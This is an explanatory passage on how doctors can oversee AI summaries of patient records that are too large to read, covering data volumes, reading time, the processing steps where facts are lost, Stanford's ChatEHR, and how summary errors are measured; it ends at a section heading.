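# Physician oversight of AI summaries when a patient's data is too large to read

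## How much data a patient generates and how much a doctor can read

Physician oversight of AI summaries means that a doctor checks the short text or list of findings that software produces from a patient's health data. Hospitals have turned to such software because there is now more data than anyone has time to read. A hospital or clinic keeps a patient's notes, orders and test results in a database called the electronic health record (EHR). Other systems may hold scans, digitised pathology slides, a genome, and readings from bedside monitors and a smartwatch. The EHR and these other systems together make up the source record. Engineers call such data multimodal because it combines text, images, numbers and continuous signals, each of which needs its own processing methods.

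A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read and write prose. EHR vendors have begun to build LLMs into their products to condense patients' notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool at UC San Diego Health, which ten physicians tried in 2024 on recent patient records. They write that the physician remains responsible for verifying the summary's accuracy. A system has a human in the loop when a person must review or approve its output before it takes effect. Oversight is a stricter term, meaning review by someone who can detect an error and act on it. To notice that a summary omits an important fact, a doctor must know or find out what the source record contains. The size of the record and the time available to read it therefore limit what any review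 can achieve.

### The size of each kind of data

Text takes up little storage space. An English word with its space needs about six bytes, so a chart of 200,000 words takes up about 1.2 megabytes (MB). Laboratory results are also compact. If one result, with its name, value, unit, normal range and date, needs 150 bytes, 10,000 results take up 1.5 MB.

Images are hundreds of times larger. A CT scanner typically produces cross-sections of 512 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel, or about half a megabyte each, so a scan of 500 cross-sections takes up about 260 MB before compression. MRI images tend to be smaller, but a scan can produce very many of them. UK Biobank, a research cohort of half a million British volunteers, has scanned 100,000 of them. The scans produced more than 12,000 images per person, according to the Society of Radiographers' *UK’s largest imaging scheme hits landmark of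 100,000 people scanned*. If each image is 256 by 256 pixels, which is an ordinary size, one person's images would take up about 1.6 gigabytes (GB, a thousand megabytes).

A single pathology slide can match that. The scanner photographs a sliver of tissue at microscope resolution so a pathologist can zoom in on individual cells. In *Integrated digital pathology at scale*, Schüffler, Geneslaw and colleagues (2021) planned storage at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for a million slides a year, at an average of 1 GB each. Median file sizes there ranged from 403 MB to 5.8 GB depending on the scanner, and the largest files reached 40 GB. According to *Digital Pathology in Hematopathology*, blood and bone-marrow slides are about 1.5 GB each, and such cases almost always need several samples and stains. One biopsy may therefore produce 10 GB or more.

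The genome is usually the biggest item, and its size depends on which stage of the processing the hospital keeps. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short, overlapping fragments so that repeated readings expose errors. Software then aligns the fragments to a reference genome of about three billion positions and lists the places where the patient differs from it. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the machines read each position 32.5 times on average. That makes roughly 100 billion letters per person, each with a reliability score. For a genome read 30 times over, *Big Data Analytics for Genomic Medicine* gives about 250 GB for the raw reads, 100 GB for the aligned reads and 1 GB for the list of variants.

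Adding these three figures together would count the same reads twice, because the raw and aligned files both contain them. *Bridge2AI recommendations for AI-ready genomic data* advises that a laboratory need keep the reads in only one format. A more realistic figure is UK Biobank's, at about 56 GB per participant. The project generated 27.5 petabytes (27.5 million gigabytes) for its 490,640 participants, according to *Optimizing UK biobank cloud-based research analysis platform*. The files that list variants for the whole cohort come to about 3 GB per participant.

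In intensive care, the amount of data per patient depends on how often the system saves a reading. *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research* reports about 17 MB per patient per day for three adults whose monitors sent values every one to five seconds; a ventilator added about 231 MB. The sample is tiny, and these figures fit poorly with the same article's monthly total of over 6 terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) from 225 beds, which implies nearly 0.9 GB per bed per day. *Feasibility of a German High-Frequency Neonatal and Pediatric Intensive Care Dataset* (Olivier, Lauterbach Oprea and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset with a rate close to the higher figure, about 3 terabytes over 3,600 patient-days, or some 0.8 GB a day. That dataset contains the full waveforms of newborns and children, with the heart's electrical trace (ECG) saved at 500 readings a second. *From intensive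 care monitors to cloud environments* (Noteboom, Kho and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 17 hours of arterial blood-pressure trace per patient at Amsterdam's university hospital, but a mean of 51, because a few patients stay for weeks.

Wearable devices also vary widely in how much data they produce, though the amounts are smaller. A heart rate saved once a minute adds up to 1,440 numbers a day, or a few kilobytes. A wrist sensor that records movement along three axes 100 times a second, at two bytes per reading, produces about 52 MB a day.

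Few patients have all of this. Customers of preventive clinics come closest, and the clinics advertise the volume. On its *Executive HEalth* page, Human Longevity promises clients "over 150 GB of information" from genome sequencing, imaging and more than 100 biomarker tests, which they can share with their primary care physician. The company does not break the figure down, but one genome kept as aligned reads could account for two thirds of it. Its competitor Fountain Life (2026) claims more than 15 billion clinical data points from over 8,000 members, or about 1.9 million per member. A single ECG lead sampled 500 times a second produces that many in little more than an hour.

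### Why bytes are a poor measure

Suppose a cancer patient's source record contains a sequenced genome, one large set of MRI images, one CT scan, ten pathology slides, data from three days in intensive care, a week of movement-sensor data and a long history at the same hospital. At the sizes given above, the record would total about 71 GB.

| Part of the record | Approximate size | What a clinician normally looks at |
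|---|---|---|
| Genome, all files | 56 GB | A report on a few selected variants |
| Ten pathology slides | 10 GB | The pathologist views the slides; other doctors read the report |
| Three days of intensive-care waveforms | 2.5 GB | Current values, trends and alarms |
| MRI, 12,000 images | 1.6 GB | The radiologist views the images; other doctors read the report |
| One week of wrist-sensor data | 0.4 GB | Daily totals or averages |
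| CT, 500 images | 0.3 GB | The radiologist views the images; other doctors read the report |
| Laboratory results, 10,000 | 1.5 MB | The values, with abnormal ones marked |
| Notes, 200,000 words | 1.2 MB | The notes themselves |

The genome makes up nearly four fifths of the bytes, and nobody reads it. A person could do nothing useful with its 100 billion letters and their reliability scores, which software uses to compute the list of variants. Even that list is far too long to read. According to Carss and colleagues, single-letter variants alone affect about 2.9 million positions in each of a person's two copies of the genome. Software has always processed genomic data before clinicians see it, and something similar is happening with scans. In UK Biobank's *More than 1,300 peer-reviewed scientific papers have been published using imaging data*, Louise Thomas of the University of Westminster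 says that researchers can now measure nearly every organ in seconds, where it used to take hours per person.

The notes make up less than one fifty-thousandth of the same record, but they are prose that clinicians write for each other, and someone has to read them to know what they contain. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for continuous text, one megabyte of notes takes about eleven hours to read.

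Reading time per clinically relevant fact is a more useful measure than size. If a chart has *W* words, a doctor reads *r* words a minute, and *F* facts in the chart bear on the decision, then reading the whole chart takes *W* / (*r* × *F*) minutes per relevant fact. At 250 words a minute, a chart of 60,000 words with 20 relevant facts takes 12 minutes per fact. In a table of 40 blood values with the abnormal ones in red, finding each abnormal value takes a few seconds. When notes get longer without adding relevant facts, *W* rises and *F* stays the same, so each fact takes longer to find.

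Notes have grown in this way too, which clinicians call note bloat. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, analysed 2.7 million outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. In about a million of the notes, which they could compare with the same author's previous note on the same patient, the median share of identical text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Together, these figures suggest that a typical note gained about 240 words over the decade, fewer than 60 of them new, though this estimate is rough because the two medians come from different sets of notes. In 2018, note authors typed only 29.4% of the average note; the rest came from templates (55.9%) and copying (14.7%).

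The comparison covers only consecutive notes by the same author, so it misses text that one doctor copied from another. Rule and colleagues also did not link note bloat to patient outcomes. Repetition has some value, since a diagnosis that appears in every note is hard to overlook, but it also hides changes. A reader who sees the same paragraph for the tenth time will skim it and may miss the one dose or date that differs.

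### The charts of 730,968 emergency visits

The problem is most acute in emergency departments, because the doctor has usually never met the patient and may have to decide within minutes. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already in the EHR when each patient arrived. They included all 730,968 adult emergency visits at an academic health system in Wisconsin between March 2006 and January 2023.

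The median visit came with 5 earlier notes and 1,735 words in 2006, and with 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. Chart length varied widely in 2022, with the middle half of charts running from about 12,600 words to about 163,000. In the last thirteen months of the study, 19.12% of visits came with more words than *Moby Dick* (206,052), and 3.74% with more than *War and Peace*. There were no earlier notes for 6.42% of visits.

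The growth since 2006 overstates how much the burden has changed, because the health system switched on its EHR that year and the first charts were nearly empty. The increase from 2010, when the median was 12,011 words, to 2022 is a fairer measure, and it is still large, at about fivefold. The counts omit the text of laboratory, radiology and procedure reports, as well as notes from other healthcare organisations, which a conscientious doctor might also want to see.

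The length of a chart mainly reflects how long and how closely one institution has known a patient, not just how sick the patient is. Over the whole period, the median was 55,642 words for patients with a primary care doctor in the same system and 6,724 for everyone else. Patients who arrived by helicopter, presumably among the most urgent, had a median of 541. Older patients also had longer charts, with a median of 80,120 words for those 65 and over and 7,926 for those under 35. The long charts therefore belong largely to older patients who are well known to the hospital and are also likely to have a history that matters.

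### The minutes available

Doctors are usually estimated to spend about five minutes on a chart. The estimate comes from an *Annals of Internal Medicine* study of roughly 100 million outpatient encounters with 155,000 US physicians. Physicians actively used the EHR for an average of 16 minutes and 14 seconds per encounter and spent a third of that time, 5 minutes and 22 seconds, on chart review, according to Healio's *Physicians spend 16 minutes using EHR for each patient encounter* (2020). FierceHealthcare's *For each patient visit physicians spend about 16 minutes* reported that the researchers worked for Cerner, the vendor of the EHR they measured. A vendor has an interest in short times, but independent work does not suggest a radically different amount of time. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found 1.1 hours of chart review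 for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.

One of the longest charts, at 206,000 words, would take 824 minutes, or nearly 14 hours, to read at 250 words a minute. In five minutes, a reader would get through 1,250 words, which is about 0.6% of that chart and about 2% of the median chart of 2022.

This calculation pairs an outpatient reading time with an emergency chart, and the figure is worse with an emergency reading time. *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) used EHR activity logs to follow 79 senior physicians through 35,187 encounters in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven system. The physicians spent a median of 1.05 minutes on record review, enough to read about 260 words, or less than 0.5% of a median Wisconsin chart. The logs leave out residents' work and some activity on the department's overview screen,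 so the whole team will have seen more. Still, Iscoe and colleagues suggest that 1.05 minutes may be too short for an adequate review.

No doctor reads a chart from the first page to the last. Emergency physicians speak of a "chart biopsy", a quick sampling of the places most likely to matter: the last discharge summary, the medication list and the latest specialist letter. A skilled reader who picks the right 1,250 words may learn most of what the visit requires. The 0.6% measures how much of the chart the doctor has read, not how much the doctor knows about the patient. But it matters for oversight, because the doctor has no independent way to notice if a summary omits or misstates something the sample missed. Even if 59% of the *Moby Dick* chart were repetition, as in the median Oregon note, and the doctor could see at a glance which text to skip, the rest would still take more than five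 and a half hours to read.

More time helps, but doctors still read little of a very large record. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026), 29 physicians in Norway reviewed the records of three patients with complicated histories, which ran to 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages. They worked in a quiet session away from clinical duties, with a two-hour slot but no time limit. They used a purpose-built tool with timelines, summaries that a physician had prepared in advance, and links to the original notes. They spent an average of 24 minutes and 20 seconds on each patient, including the time to write their own summary and a follow-up plan, and opened about eight notes. Even under these conditions, which hardly any clinic can offer, they relied on another physician's summaries. If an LLM wrote the summaries instead, doctors would work in much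 the same way, and the reliability of the summaries would matter just as much.

Physicians have little time to spare. Patterson and colleagues note that emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes each for the interview, examination, orders, treatment, consultations, discharge and chart. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) shadowed 20 emergency physicians in Los Angeles in 2019. The physicians spent more of a shift at the computer (34.1%) than with patients (26.9%), and then a median of 1.3 more hours in the EHR after it ended. Time is also short in primary care, though visits are slightly longer. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* found that in-person visits at the US Veterans Health Administration averaged 23.9 minutes, of which 35%,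 or about eight minutes, went on all EHR work.

### What doctors missed before AI summaries

If doctors see such a small part of the record, they must have been missing things before LLMs arrived, and a fair judgement of an AI summary has to use that as its baseline. The best-documented failures concern new test results. In *Frequency of Failure to Inform Patients of Clinically Significant Outpatient Test Results*, Casalino, Dunham and colleagues (2009) reviewed the charts of 5,434 patients aged 50 to 69 at 23 US primary care practices. They found 1,889 clearly abnormal results. For 135 of these (7.1%), the practice had not told the patient or had not recorded doing so. The rate ranged from zero at some practices to about 26% at the worst.

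Doctors sometimes fail to follow up on an abnormal result in time, even after opening an electronic alert about that one result. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, traced 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans at a US veterans' hospital and its clinics. Clinicians had not opened 18.1% of the alerts within two weeks, and 7.7% of all the scans still lacked follow-up after four weeks. Opening the alert made little difference. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

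Both studies cover new results that someone had already flagged as abnormal. They do not measure how often a doctor overlooks an old fact buried in note 212 of 359, such as a past reaction to a drug or a nodule that a radiologist wanted to see again in a year. The chart studies do not measure that rate either, since Patterson and colleagues counted words and Iscoe and colleagues counted minutes. The rate is probably higher than 7%, because nothing draws the doctor's attention to the old fact, but this is an inference. The missing rate matters because hospitals now want LLMs to find old facts in long charts. To learn whether a summary improves on a doctor alone, a trial would need to give some physicians the usual one to five minutes with the chart and others the same amount of time with a summary, then check both groups against a complete reading.

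## How software turns a large record into a short summary

The cancer patient's source record in the example above is 71 GB, and a 300-word summary of it is less than 2 KB. Most of this reduction happens before an LLM receives anything. Specialists and specialised software turn the images, genome and sensor data into short reports. Together with the notes and laboratory results, these come to roughly 3 MB of text, which the LLM must then shorten more than a thousandfold.

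Any summary leaves out most of the record, even one that a doctor writes by hand. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' own summaries of 5,000 hospital admissions with the underlying notes, which contained 2.9 million sentences. An LLM classified the sentences, though its labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians. It labeled 5.9% of the sentences as appearing directly in a summary, 30.5% as supporting something in it, and 63.5% as having no connection to it. Leaving out a fact from the record counts as an omission only if the fact is clinically relevant.

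Suppose the cancer patient once had a severe reaction to the contrast dye that radiologists inject before some CT scans. The only record of it is one sentence in an emergency note written nine years ago at another hospital. The software could lose that sentence at any of six steps: collecting the data, selecting part of it, splitting what is too long, extracting facts, merging them and writing the summary.

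### How images, genomes and sensor readings become text

A radiologist or an imaging model turns a scan into findings. An imaging model is a neural network trained on many labelled scans, and it can report only the kinds of finding its training covered. A model that looks only for bleeding and fractures will not report a nodule. A 260 MB CT scan becomes a report of perhaps 200 words, and an LLM that works from the report cannot recover what the report leaves out. The doctor could open the images, but the summary would give no reason to do so.

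Genomic software filters the millions of positions at which the patient differs from the reference genome. It typically removes variants that are common in the population, then those unlikely to affect a protein, and keeps those in genes that researchers have linked to the patient's condition. A laboratory specialist reviews what remains and reports a few variants. The result depends on what geneticists knew at the time, so a variant that the laboratory set aside in 2019 may matter now. The report in the chart stays the same until someone repeats the analysis, and a summary of it can look complete even when the report is outdated.

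Software usually reduces sensor streams to averages. If a patient's heart beats 60 times a minute all day except for five minutes at 180, the daily average is 60.4. A doctor who sees only that average cannot know about the five minutes at 180.

Some research models avoid these losses by processing the signal directly. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) criticises early systems that rewrote sensor signals as text for depending on hand-designed summaries and losing information. In newer models such as SensorLLM, one network converts the signal into the kind of numbers an LLM uses internally for words, so the LLM can answer questions about a movement trace or an ECG. SensorLM learns to match sensor recordings with written descriptions. The article reports strong results in drafting reports, answering questions and classifying disease. *Learning Longitudinal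 Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) describes similar progress with models trained on millions of medical images, models that predict the effects of genetic variants, and models that combine several types of health data.

Software that does well on such tasks is still far from reliably summarising one patient's scans, slides, genome and notes together. Hospital summarisers mostly work from text. For example, ChatEHR, which Stanford's hospitals use to query patient records with LLMs, takes in diagnostic reports but not the underlying images.

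### Collecting and selecting the text

Software first requests the data from each system that holds part of the record. Data can be missing because a system is not connected or its copy is out of date. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that ChatEHR's engineers began with a reporting database that updated only once a night, so it lacked the current day's results. They then tried to combine it with live messages from the EHR, but the two sources were hard to reconcile. They settled on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging data between health systems.

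The note about the dye reaction will arrive only if the two hospitals share records. Outside records can change a diagnosis. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) quote a ChatEHR user on a lymph node biopsy that almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to explain. ChatEHR found a record from outside Stanford of an earlier diagnosis of a rare skin-type cancer, which led the pathologists to a definite answer. If that record had not arrived, a summary could not have shown them that it existed.

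The software next narrows the text by date, type of document or content. Kahl and colleagues tested a summariser from the EHR vendor Epic that accepted only hospital discharge summaries and physicians' notes from emergency and outpatient visits. Some software also removes routine material. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* describes a filter that drops items such as routine vital signs but keeps events such as a new irregular heartbeat. The filter cuts inputs of 3,000 to 6,000 words to about 2,000. This is sensible in most cases, but it could also remove signs of a slow change in routine values.

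Date limits are especially risky for old facts. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with 1,000 questions about 100 patient histories, written as synthetic dialogues based on real hospital records. In one test, the models received only the most recent part of each history. Qwen3-8B answered 83.8% of questions correctly when the evidence was in one of the last three admissions, but 36.1% when it was at least 21 admissions back. A two-year limit would certainly remove the note about the dye reaction. If the screen shows the date range, the doctor can see that older notes are missing, but not what they contain.

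### Splitting what does not fit

LLMs process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the most text a model can process at once, counted in tokens. The Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues tested in 2024 had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together. That is about 6,000 English words, or a tenth of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin in 2022. One physician could tell that only two notes had fitted, and complained.

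Structured data can fill the context window faster than its size on disk suggests. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (Kaul, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical medical code takes 8 to 20 tokens when written out as text. At that rate, just the names of the cancer patient's 10,000 laboratory results would take 80,000 to 200,000 tokens, compared with about 270,000 for the 200,000 words of notes.

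When a record exceeds an LLM's context window, software can cut it into chunks and send each one to the LLM separately. If "severe reaction" ends one chunk and "to contrast dye" begins the next, neither chunk contains the whole fact. *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text* describes software that reconstructs cancer treatments from notes. Its LLMs handled partial sentences poorly, so the developers sent only complete sentences that mentioned a treatment. This method can still miss the reason for stopping a drug, which may be in a following sentence that does not name the drug.

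Software can also search the chunks and send only those that best match a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A chunk that uses different words from the question may never reach the LLM. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* compared four ways of cutting up a medical knowledge base, using thirty questions about recovery from nose surgery. Fixed-length chunks gave the worst results. Chunks that followed the meaning of the text gave the best, but only half of their answers were fully accurate. The test did not use patient records, which are messier. The doctor sees a fluent answer, with no sign of the chunks that the search left out.

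### Extracting, merging and writing

The LLM next turns each chunk into a list of facts or events. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system for mental health records that builds a timeline of events before it writes anything. In a review with two psychiatric clinicians, 3.96% of the events were errors. A reader can check the events on a timeline against the notes, but this cannot reveal events missing from the timeline.

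When software merges information, it has to remove duplicates and settle contradictions. Thirty later notes may contain "no known allergies", copied from one to the next, while only the emergency note records the dye reaction. Software that follows the majority, or the most recent note, will drop the reaction. The doctor can notice this only if the software displays the conflict instead of resolving it.

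Some systems update a running summary with each new batch of notes. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ObGynLongBench*, using real records of 976 pregnancies at one Chinese hospital and 1,500 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions. They updated the summary in seven-day steps. On questions that required evidence from well before the decision, three LLMs scored an average of 51.7% with the running summary and about 56% with the full record. The running summary also used twice as many tokens as the full record. Its lower score may reflect lost details, since something left out in week 10 because it seemed unimportant could be decisive in week 30.

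The LLM can still omit facts when it writes the final text. In one of Kahl and colleagues' cases, the summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had read.

A summary can omit much of a note's detail and still do well on a single test. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) shortened hospital admission notes from an average of 412 words to 87 and trained models to predict heart failure from them. The paper describes the short versions as about 20 times smaller, but its own word counts give a factor of less than five. With the short versions, the chance that a model ranked a random patient with heart failure above one without it fell only from 93.9% to 90.0%. Heart failure leaves many traces in a note, such as breathlessness, swollen legs and several drugs, so a summary can lose some of them and still point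 to the diagnosis, but the dye reaction left only one trace.

Doctors are often poorly placed to notice errors in a summary of a long record. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* points out that such a summary may be a doctor's first encounter with the patient. A doctor can compare a visit summary with memory of the visit, but without that memory may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from an error.

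### How small losses add up

If collection is perfect and each of the other five steps keeps 98% of the relevant facts it receives, the summary will contain 0.98^5, or 90.4%, of them. For a chart with 20 relevant facts, the summary will omit about two on average. If the losses are independent, only 13% of such summaries will include all 20.

The 98% is an assumption, and real losses are unlikely to be independent. A fact that appears in many notes has several chances to survive, which favours chronic diagnoses over a reaction recorded once. Errors may also cluster in certain patients. Xiang and colleagues studied two consecutive decisions for each of 240 patients. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the second decision right 61.4% of the time after a correct first answer and 48.8% after a wrong one, though the difference for Gemini 3 Flash was under one percentage point. If errors cluster, more summaries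 could be complete and a few much worse, even with the same average loss.

When a hospital tests one of these systems, a reviewer who compares the finished summary only with the extracted facts may find it 98% complete, even though it omits a tenth of the relevant facts in the record.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

ChatEHR puts most of these steps into daily use. Stanford had previously given staff a secure chat tool, but they had to copy text into it from the chart. ChatEHR opens inside the EHR and fetches the record itself. Shah and colleagues divide the platform into three functions:

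- Data orchestration collects the parts of the record that fit a given time range, type of encounter, location or other criterion.
- Context management combines the data with the user's question in a form that saves tokens.
- Model routing chooses an LLM according to the number of tokens. If the record exceeds the model's context window, the router splits it into chunks, processes them in parallel and reassembles the responses.

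According to Stanford HAI, separate LLM calls can handle medications, laboratory results and procedures at the same time. The platform accepts records of up to 20 million tokens, and about 65% of queries in the first months involved at least 120,000. Stanford HAI describes response times of under a second, but in Shah and colleagues' logs, most answers took up to 20 seconds and answers about larger records took up to 50. Assembling a large record accounted for about two thirds of the wait.

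Before a chat begins, the user chooses data sources and a time range. Only a third of sessions used every available type of data, so most sessions began with some data missing. ChatEHR's standing instructions tell the LLM that if it cannot find an answer, it should say that the information may lie outside the selected period. This helps a doctor who asks about reactions to contrast dye, but not one who asks for a general summary without thinking of the dye.

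Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. In roughly three months, 1,075 people completed the training video and became users. Shah and colleagues report 23,000 sessions for this period, but elsewhere they count 16,427 conversations with 23,633 responses, so the 23,000 "sessions" are probably responses. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

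About 75% of sessions consisted of one question and one answer, so most users did not ask a follow-up question. Summaries were the most common request, at 30% of queries, and contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support. The logs of a single exchange cannot show whether the doctor then opened the original notes.

The same platform runs seven automations, each applying a fixed prompt to a fixed selection of data. One screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care. Others look for infections after surgery or for patients who could move to a less intensive unit. For a new automation, Stanford prepares a test set with answers that clinicians agreed on, and repeats the test whenever the underlying LLM changes. The team cannot do this for open chat, where it identified 849 clusters of medical tasks.

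A fixed task is easier to test, but software may still do it poorly. In Stanford's two pilots, two thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with only an eighth of those for nurses at the end of a shift. Feedback from daily use is also incomplete. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they gave feedback on, but this figure does not include eligible patients whom the software failed to flag.

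### A fixed list of questions for each disease

In a free-form summary, the LLM selects what to include. The Epic tool used one prompt for every specialty, although an emergency physician and a primary care doctor look for different things. In the extract-then-abstract method, clinicians decide in advance which items a summary for a given disease must cover, and the LLM searches the record for each one.

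Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built such a system for patients admitted with heart failure. It works in four steps:

1. The software selects the most recent discharge summary, admission note, outpatient note and heart ultrasound report.
2. An LLM goes through each note for every item on the list, such as the heart's pumping strength, the dose of diuretics and past cardiac procedures. With *N* notes and *K* items, this fills a table of *N* × *K* cells, some of them empty.
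3. The software groups the answers and keeps the type and date of the note that each one came from.
4. A second LLM call writes the summary under fixed headings, points out contradictions between notes and adds references to them.

In a small trial, eight physicians answered questions about patients about as accurately with these summaries as without them. The method helps oversight mainly by making some omissions visible. If the heading for the heart's pumping strength is empty, the doctor knows to look for it, but a free-form summary could leave it out without any sign. Developers can also test each item separately.

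The list helps only with the questions on it. If a heart-failure list has no question about contrast dye, the LLM will always miss the reaction, even if it reads perfectly. The selection step would lose it too, because Verma and colleagues excluded emergency notes, notes from outside institutions, and laboratory results that did not appear in a note. The cancer patient would need several lists, and someone would have to decide which ones apply. It seems sensible to combine a fixed list for each known disease with a broader search for rare but serious facts.

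### What larger context windows solve

Context windows have grown greatly since the Epic test. Kahl and colleagues mention 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The smaller window would hold all the notes for at least four in five of the Wisconsin emergency visits. For these patients, software no longer needs to split the notes or exclude old ones to make the rest fit, so it could send the nine-year-old emergency note with everything else.

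The LLM still has to find the sentence and recognise its importance. In Xiang and colleagues' test, the full history averaged about 31,000 tokens, and all 17 models had windows more than twice that size. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 79.1% when given only the relevant evidence and 68.7% when given the full history. Accuracy fell further as records got longer. The best specialised medical model scored 61.3% on full histories. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) also found that some models did much worse on longer records, although longer records tend to belong to more complicated patients.

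Sending less text can therefore work better, but the advantage is easy to overstate. Akinrele and colleagues compared full histories with a selection of about 7,000 tokens that combined retrieved passages and extracted facts. On questions that the record could answer, the selection scored 63.1% and full histories 44.8%. But one of the four models usually failed to produce any valid answer from a full history, and the gap is only about four points when that model is excluded. With full histories, the models did worst on questions with a false premise, recognising the problem only 14.8% of the time. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) also found that retrieval was better for recognising that information was absent, but that full notes were better for reasoning about changes over time.

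Letting the LLM search the record in several rounds is more promising. For example, an LLM that finds a planned CT scan could then search for past reactions to contrast dye. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, searching in several rounds raised the average score of three models from 59.6% to 64.2% and used about 16% more tokens than reading the record once.

Most of these tests used small models or the faster, cheaper versions of commercial ones, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably score higher. But hospitals that process thousands of long records have a financial reason to use cheaper models.

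In the five-step example, a context window large enough to make splitting unnecessary would raise the share of surviving facts from 90.4% to 92.2%. But if the longer text caused the extraction step to keep 95% of facts instead of 98%, the share would be 89.4%, slightly below the original 90.4%.

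## False statements and missing findings in AI summaries

Software that summarizes a patient's record can omit facts and add false ones. An LLM generates text that is likely given its input, and likely text is not always true. Most evaluations find more missing facts than false statements, but their methods differ so much that few of the rates are comparable.

### Three kinds of error

A hallucination is a statement in the summary that nothing in the source record supports. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the record that the summary leaves out.

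One summary in the UC San Diego test described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the heart and the main artery, as moderate, but it was severe according to the cardiology note. Kahl and colleagues class this as a hallucination, but under the definitions above it is an inaccuracy, because the record contains the correct value. The error could do harm because severe stenosis is often a reason to replace the valve, whereas doctors usually just monitor moderate stenosis. The kidney transplant assessment missing from another summary in the same test is an omission.

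In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a recording of a consultation. Their example of a hallucination is a note of "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain. The error is hard to spot because it looks like the answer to a routine question.

Some cases are harder to classify. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* describes summaries of calls about heart attack patients. In one call, the doctors mentioned an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, and the LLM added a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver failure can cause. Raters called this a hallucination because neither doctor had mentioned it, though it may have been correct. The LLM also sometimes reported a drug as given when the doctor had only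 considered giving it.

The type of error determines how a doctor could discover it. An inaccuracy conflicts with a passage in the patient's record that the doctor can look up. A hallucination has no corresponding passage, so a search for one finds nothing. An omitted finding is in the record, but nothing in the summary prompts the doctor to look for it.

### Measuring the share of supported facts

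The usual measure, FActScore, splits a summary into single facts and calculates the percentage that the source record supports. For example, "68-year-old woman with severe aortic stenosis, on warfarin" contains four facts: her age, sex, valve disease and drug. If the record shows that she takes a different blood thinner instead, it supports three of the four, and the sentence scores 75%.

FActScore is the percentage of a summary's facts that the record supports, so it does not measure what the summary leaves out. Completeness is *C*/*F*, where *F* is the number of relevant facts in the record and *C* is the number of those the summary covers. Suppose a chart has 20 relevant facts, and a summary contains ten true facts that cover eight of them. Its FActScore is 100% and its completeness is 40%. A summary that gives only the patient's correct age and sex also has a FActScore of 100%. Finding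 *F* requires someone to read the record and decide which facts are relevant, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Stanford uses a variant of this measure to monitor ChatEHR. Shah and colleagues adapted it from VeriFact, a program that checks statements against the EHR. Their software splits each summary into 500-character passages and retrieves up to 200 similar passages from the record for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the retrieved passages support every clinically relevant fact, and a second prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies. In 719 summaries from September to December 2025, the software counted an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. The averages were similar in the earlier pilot of 447 summaries, at 0.74 and 1.75.

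Half of the 719 summaries contained at most one unsupported claim, but the average was 2.33, so the other half averaged at least 3.7. In the pilot, a manual review found that most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

These counts come from an LLM, not from clinicians. If the software fails to retrieve the passage that supports a true statement, it may count that statement as a hallucination. If Gemini accepts a wrong date, the software misses an inaccuracy. The software does not count omissions.

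### Early error rates

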